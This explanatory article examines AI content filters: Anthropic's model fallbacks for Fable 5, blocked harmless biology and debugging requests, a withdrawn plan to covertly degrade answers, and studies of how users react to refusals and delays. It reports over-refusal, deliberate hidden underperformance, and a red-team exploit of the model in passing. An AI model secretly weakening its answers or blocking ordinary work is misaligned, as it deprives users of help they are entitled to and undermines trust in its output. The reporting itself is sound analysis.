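Independent testers found much higher rates because their tests include many hard science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks. Vals AI found that the filters blocked nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

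Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much a fallback can save. When Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, the combined score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every blocked question as wrong, the score was 55.56%. If both scores come from the same answers, the difference means that the filter blocked 37.62% of the questions and Opus 4.8 then got them right. Only 6.82% of all answers were wrong, so even if every one of those was also a blocked question, Opus 4.8 got

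37.62 / (37.62 + 6.82) ≈ 85%

of the blocked questions right. For questions like these, a switch costs the user very little and an outright refusal costs a lot.

The result was less encouraging on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, where the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder, but changing models in the middle of a long task probably does more harm than changing between two questions.

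### Why Anthropic made the filters so broad

Anthropic knew that the filters would block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked because good and dangerous research can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, but someone planning a weapon can describe the work in the same terms.

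Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that a filter resists jailbreaks better if it also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. An attacker who finds a small gap in the filter will then usually reach something in that band, and needs a much better attack to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filters.

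This is a good argument for users who rarely ask about biology, since they got a better model sooner. The arrangement is also fair to people who ask about their lab results, as long as Opus gives them a decent answer. Professional biologists benefited much less, because the filter blocked the skills they wanted.

The case for the margin is weaker when the second model can do what the filter is meant to prevent. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8. For these requests, switching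 models prevents almost no harm. The filter may still have been useful as a margin against worse attacks, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

The blog Rentier Digital reports that after Fable 5 returned, only three of the twelve debugging tasks in a coding test called BridgeBench reached the model. The testers scored the other nine zero because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The result shows how often the filter intervened in ordinary-looking work, but it is almost no guide to how well users' debugging went, since Opus 4.8 may have fixed the bugs.

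On August 6, Anthropic replaced the biology filter in its apps and on its own developer platform, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. It rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

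The 85% refers to all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't give rates of missed detections for the old and new filters, although it says it checked that the new one still generally catches dangerous material. If that holds, the improvement came largely from distinguishing harmless from harmful requests more accurately, which a higher threshold alone can't do.

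In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions, probably referring to the August reduction. It also reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

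### The safeguard that users weren't meant to notice

Anthropic first planned to handle requests about frontier model development by deliberately making Fable 5's answers less useful, without notifying the user or switching models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That estimate covers only this safeguard, so it can't be compared with the 5% of sessions for the filters as a whole.

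Handing a blocked reply to another model would be an ideal fallback if a smooth conversation were all that mattered. The reply comes on time, stays on the subject and sounds like the same model. The Alexa Prize bots did something similar when they discarded an unsuitable reply and used another, and users had no reason to mind. But a smooth conversation does not show that the best intervention is one that nobody notices.

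A person chatting with a socialbot loses nothing when it chooses a different remark, but a programmer who asks for help with training code expects the model's best attempt. If the answer is deliberately poor, the programmer may spend days looking for a fault the system introduced. The programmer also won't know to rephrase the question or try another model, because nothing shows that a safeguard intervened.

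Secret interventions also cast doubt on ordinary replies. Suppose 5% of normal answers are poor and weakened answers always are. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, a poor answer has only about a 0.6% chance of being deliberate. But for a researcher whose requests trigger the safeguard 20% of the time, the chance is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

The people most affected would have good reason to distrust every disappointing answer, including the one in six that was just a normal mistake.

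A hidden safeguard would also make false positives much harder to find. Users could complain that "What is protein?" had triggered the filter because a notice told them that the model had switched. Without the notice, they would have seen only a bad answer.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. This reason for secrecy had little to do with smooth conversation. Hiding the safeguard is a real advantage, because an attacker who sees each block can keep changing the wording until one version gets through. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives with the visible safeguard. With a fallback, though, a user who gets a false positive sees a notice and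 an answer from Opus 4.8, which seems much easier to accept than secretly weakened work.

AI researchers reacted angrily. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the plan "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Anthropic apologized within two days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) replaces the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of request altogether. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but wrote that the change didn't fully restore trust.

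Users can miss a model switch if the notice appears where they don't look. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers couldn't tell which model had written them. A caller to a voice agent can't see Anthropic's marker either, so the developer needs to have the agent announce the switch. "I'm switching to a different model now" takes less than three seconds to say, and the agent needs to say it only once if later turns stay with the same model.

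## Experiments on how people take refusals and delays

After a block, a system can refuse flatly, give a reason, answer in part or delay. Researchers have compared these options by giving similar people different replies. Most of the experiments below used typed refusals that seemed to come from the model, and none tested a content filter in a live call. Their results on wording should still apply fairly well to filters, because a user who reads "I can't answer that" can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. The experiments don't cover sentences that a filter cuts off halfway.

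### Partial help against a flat refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot replies in a text-based experiment. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, and the researchers supplied a motive for every question. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes might be to compile a coffee-table book or to find material to offend people.

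Each participant got four full answers and four replies that held something back, one of each kind:

- Flat refusal: "I can't answer that."
- Explanation: the chatbot declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection: the chatbot declines but offers information on a safer, related subject.
- Partial help: the chatbot gives general information without usable detail, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.

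Participants rated each reply immediately on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and several other qualities. Flat refusal, explanation, redirection and partial help all scored worse than a full answer. Of the four, flat refusal scored worst and partial help scored best. Partial help lowered every favourable rating, such as satisfaction, by less than half as much as flat refusal did.

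The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and the participant's motive made almost no difference. The researchers had worded every question to look harmless on its own, so a refusal would often have looked like a mistake. The study is therefore a better guide to how people react to false positives than to blocks of plainly dangerous requests.

An operator can script a fixed message to apologize, decline, give a reason or suggest another topic. Partial help gives general information about the user's question, so it has to come from a model, through regeneration or model fallback. The user then waits longer, and the filter has to check the new reply.

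Partial help, as Zheng and colleagues define it, also lacks candour, because the reply appears cooperative but is deliberately vague. Their participants rated each reply as soon as they had read it and never took a second turn, so they had little chance to notice what was missing. Someone who relied on the answer at work would eventually notice, and might feel as cheated as the researchers who objected to Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5's answers in secret. Adding "I've left out the specifics" would fix this, but the experiment didn't test whether people would still rate the replies well with that sentence included.

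### Explanations that wear out

Real users may run into several refusals in one sitting. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people typed answers to 18 factual questions. The researchers had prepared the answers, which appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. Some were true and some were false. Most groups also got two or four refusals among the 18, either bare ("I'm unable to answer that question") or with a short reason, such as conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and the refusals scored as follows:

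| Refusals among 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals the gain was small and not statistically significant.

Nahar and colleagues treat this as an effect of frequency, but the reasons given for the refusals may instead have lost their effect through repetition. The study used only two reasons, so people with two refusals read each one once, and people with four read each one twice. Either possibility is a concern for operators, because false positives cluster by subject and the same user is likely to get the same reason again.

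The refusals didn't spoil the rest of the session. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21 for people who got two explained refusals and 3.38 for people who got none. The other 16 replies in the first group must therefore have averaged about

(18 × 3.21 − 2 × 1.91) / 16 ≈ 3.37,

which is almost the same as 3.38. Nearly all of the loss came from the refusals themselves. They didn't make the remaining answers seem more trustworthy either.

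Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Tuning a filter only for user satisfaction would therefore favor turning it off.

In these refusals, the machine said it didn't know the answer, which reflects only on the machine. A filter's reason, such as Anthropic's message about "cyber harm", also suggests that the user might be doing something wrong, so people may react worse to it.

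The effect of tone is less clear. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 22 creative writers react to a text chatbot that refused ordinary requests for writing help. The researchers varied the reason, the tone (standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical) and whether the chatbot first asked why the writer wanted help. No version suited everyone. Reactions depended on the stage of the work, the writer's beliefs about writing and the role they wanted AI to play. In an earlier round with eight writers, one thought an opening question would make the refusal "gentler".

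The romantic version, which began one refusal with "My dearest", comes closest to declining in character. But a tone that a chatbot adopts for one message is very different from a companion whose personality the user has known for months, or from a simulated patient. These studies did not test whether such a character should decline in its own voice or step out of it.

### Whether people leave

People who dislike a refusal may keep talking anyway. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real typed conversations with 15 models to measure what users did next.

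Comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. Kireyev's solution uses the randomness in how models choose words. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. For the conversations in which the model refused, the effect of refusing is

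share of users who wrote again − share who would have written again after an answer.

Nobody can observe the second share directly, so Kireyev estimated it from similar conversations in which the model had answered, adjusting for the request's content and apparent risk.

Thirteen sets of conversations were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

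Before the adjustment, users of an open model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After it, the difference was only about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who compares blocked conversations with all the others could easily blame the filter for departures that would have happened anyway.

People sometimes continue a conversation after a refusal because they are still trying to get what they asked for, so a company that counted only whether they keep sending messages would wrongly score them as satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

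Kireyev's results also hint that wording matters. With one version of GPT-4, short refusals were associated with a drop of 16.6 points and long ones with a drop of 9.6. This fits the poor ratings for flat refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*, but the model determined the length of each refusal, and the shortest ones may have gone to the users who were most likely to leave.

Kireyev's method for studying model refusals should also work for many output filters, because a model's replies to the same request vary and the filter will block some and pass others. It would work badly for an input filter that always treats the same message the same way, because there would be no answered copy of a blocked message to compare. Kireyev had this problem with a Llama 2 model that refused 68% of risky requests, so predictably that the effect of refusing couldn't be measured from the logs.

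### Delays and "let me see"

Every refusal so far arrived as text. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested delay in live speech. Fifty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with nine characters, including a shop manager and a hotel receptionist, whose replies came from a language model. Each character took about 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. While the participant waited, the character did one of three things:

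- It stood still and said nothing.
- It stood still under a loading icon, with a processing sound.
- It made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

At the end, participants picked the characters they had liked most and least:

| Delay | Most liked | Least liked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

If delay had made no difference, each number would be about 18.

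When the character waited in silence, participants rated a 6.5-second delay worse than a 1.5-second one on every question, including how competent the character seemed and how awkward the participants felt. The spoken filler made waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem shorter. It didn't significantly improve the other ratings, and the loading icon had no significant effect on any of them. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants preferred the spoken filler for future systems, 12 preferred the icon and seven preferred to have neither.

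Maslych and colleagues advise designers to keep delays under 4 seconds, but they tested only three delays, too few to locate the limit that exactly. When the silence lengthened from 1.5 to 4 seconds, only the rating for speed fell significantly.

A filter can delay a reply by checking it or by having it rewritten. Checking adds little delay. The voice pipeline described earlier would start speaking after about 1.5 seconds with a small guard model and 1.9 with a general model, close to the shortest delay in the experiment, where a filler made no significant difference. Rewriting adds much more. By the earlier estimate, one rewrite would raise the storytelling robot's delay from about 4 seconds to 6.2, nearly the same as the step from the experiment's middle delay to its longest. A filler is therefore worth preparing for rewrites, but hardly for checks.

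The comparison has several weak points. Each character in the experiment replied with the same delay throughout, so participants could get used to it, whereas a rewrite delays one reply among many fast ones. Participants pressed a button to talk, so no character mistook a pause for the end of a turn. Most were students, and the average age was 22. Participants could also see the character think, whereas a telephone caller has only the voice. About as many participants found the gestures more helpful as preferred the voice.

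The experiment's main weakness as evidence about filters is that every wait ended in a proper answer. When a filter causes the wait, "Hmm, let's see..." may be followed by a refusal, and the small-talk robot study suggested that people judge a pause partly by what follows it.

Earlier studies reviewed by Maslych and colleagues found that a bare "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while a fuller phrase such as "let me think" avoids this. People also rated systems that filled the wait with phrases like "I've found a flight for you" as more appropriate than silent ones. However, a filler played before a filter has finished checking should not promise an answer, as that phrase does, because the filter may then block the answer.

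### What companion-app users blame on the filter

An experiment lasts less than an hour and the participant has no history with the chatbot, whereas users of companion apps may have talked to the same character for years. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. About a quarter of the posts (847) were mainly about the companies' rules and moderation, and only 200 were mainly about being happy with the relationship.

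Some users described whole scenes disappearing. One, who had been able to have sex with a character the month before, could no longer kiss the character's neck, and wrote that "sometimes even going to the bedroom together would be deleted by the filter". Others said their companion's replies had become shorter or shallower, which they blamed on stricter censorship or a model update.

They may have been right, but users have no way to check. A new model, a memory fault or a cheaper setting could also make a character duller. Once people know that a hidden filter deletes some things, they can easily blame it for any other change. A few users even suspected that human moderators were influencing the replies during their chats. Conversely, some users treat a restriction on sexual content as a change in their partner's personality.

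Chang and colleagues recommend that companies announce such changes in advance and explain them inside the app. Marking each deletion would help too, because a user who sees "a filter removed this reply" on some messages has less reason to blame the filter for the rest.

The posts are good evidence of how some users interpret filters, but they can't show how often filters delete scenes, what caused any particular change, or how many users mind. People with a complaint have more reason to post, as with the forum threads about ChatGPT's voice mode. Also, 93.6% of the posts came from five communities, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI.

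The selection method may add further bias. The researchers started with more than 1.3 million posts and found relevant examples partly by searching for phrases such as "I'm in love", but also "deleted her" and "bug ruined our chats", which would bring in troubled relationships.

The odds that a post was mainly about rules and moderation rose by 36% a year, enough to raise a share of 20% to about 25% in a year. Filters may have become more intrusive, or the novelty of an AI partner may have worn off and people wrote fewer posts about other things. More than 90% of the people who posted did so only once, so the posts can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

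### The case for a noticeable break

A clumsy interruption isn't always harmful. A conversation that sounds natural can itself be a hazard, as with Google Duplex, because people can easily forget that they are talking to a machine.

The posts lend this concern some support. In 558 of them, users wrote mainly about their own behaviour and its effects, including compulsive use and distress when separated from their AI partner. Maslych and colleagues raise a related concern about medical and other high-stakes uses, where people may trust a humanlike agent too much to check what it tells them. For these uses they suggest plainer signals, such as a loading icon, even though users preferred the spoken fillers. Qin and colleagues go further and propose deliberately refusing some harmless requests, so that writers stop and think about whether they want AI to do the work. Their study explored how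 22 writers reacted but didn't measure whether refusals changed their habits.

A plain break in the conversation is also easier to recognize. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in mental-health conversations. Participants included chatbot users and mental-health professionals. One user preferred blunt refusals because "they're easy to identify". She said gentle redirections were camouflaged and made it harder to work out what was going on. Stock wording probably makes refusals easier to recognize. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals in one test were identical, though newer models vary their wording more.

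But the same user had felt shame when she first met such a refusal. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help him in an online quarrel, although he knew that it was "just the machine with safety protocols". His reaction complicates the argument that the break works by reminding people they are talking to a machine, because he already knew that and was hurt anyway. A third user took the refusal as a friend's disloyalty, so the break didn't remind him that he was talking to a machine.

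A refusal can do more harm to someone in distress. A professional in the study warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". False positives make this worse. When one man mentioned that a single drink now tired him more than it had when he was young, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared.

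The harm from a refusal may not last. Tang and colleagues asked survey participants to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, so participants expected the harm to fade. One user was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had done "the right thing"; he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same advice was close to useless for another user, who was afraid that calling a crisis line might bring the police to her door. Thirteen of the 32 users surveyed had experienced such refusals themselves, and the researchers took their examples from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences predominate.

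The main problem with using a filter's interruptions as reminders is their timing. A filter responds to what someone has just said, not to how dependent they have become. It may not trigger during months of friendly daily chat, then interrupt on the evening the user first mentions wanting to die. If people need reminding that a companion is a machine, an operator can do it at the start, or at intervals when little is at stake. Users and professionals in the interviews both wanted the limits explained before anyone came to rely on the chatbot.

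When a filter interrupts a painful conversation, its message can be obvious without being cold. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred wording that blamed the system and didn't imply that the user had done something wrong. One proposed a "listening mode", in which the chatbot would explain that it was less reliable on this subject but let the person keep talking. A message such as "An automatic rule stopped my answer. You haven't done anything wrong, and you can keep talking to me" would remind users that they are talking to a machine while still letting them continue.

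None of these studies tested such a line on people in distress. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a scripted user with suicidal thoughts turns down their advice to seek help. It concluded that how they should respond is still an open question, and that answering it will take experiments on whether people go on to get help.
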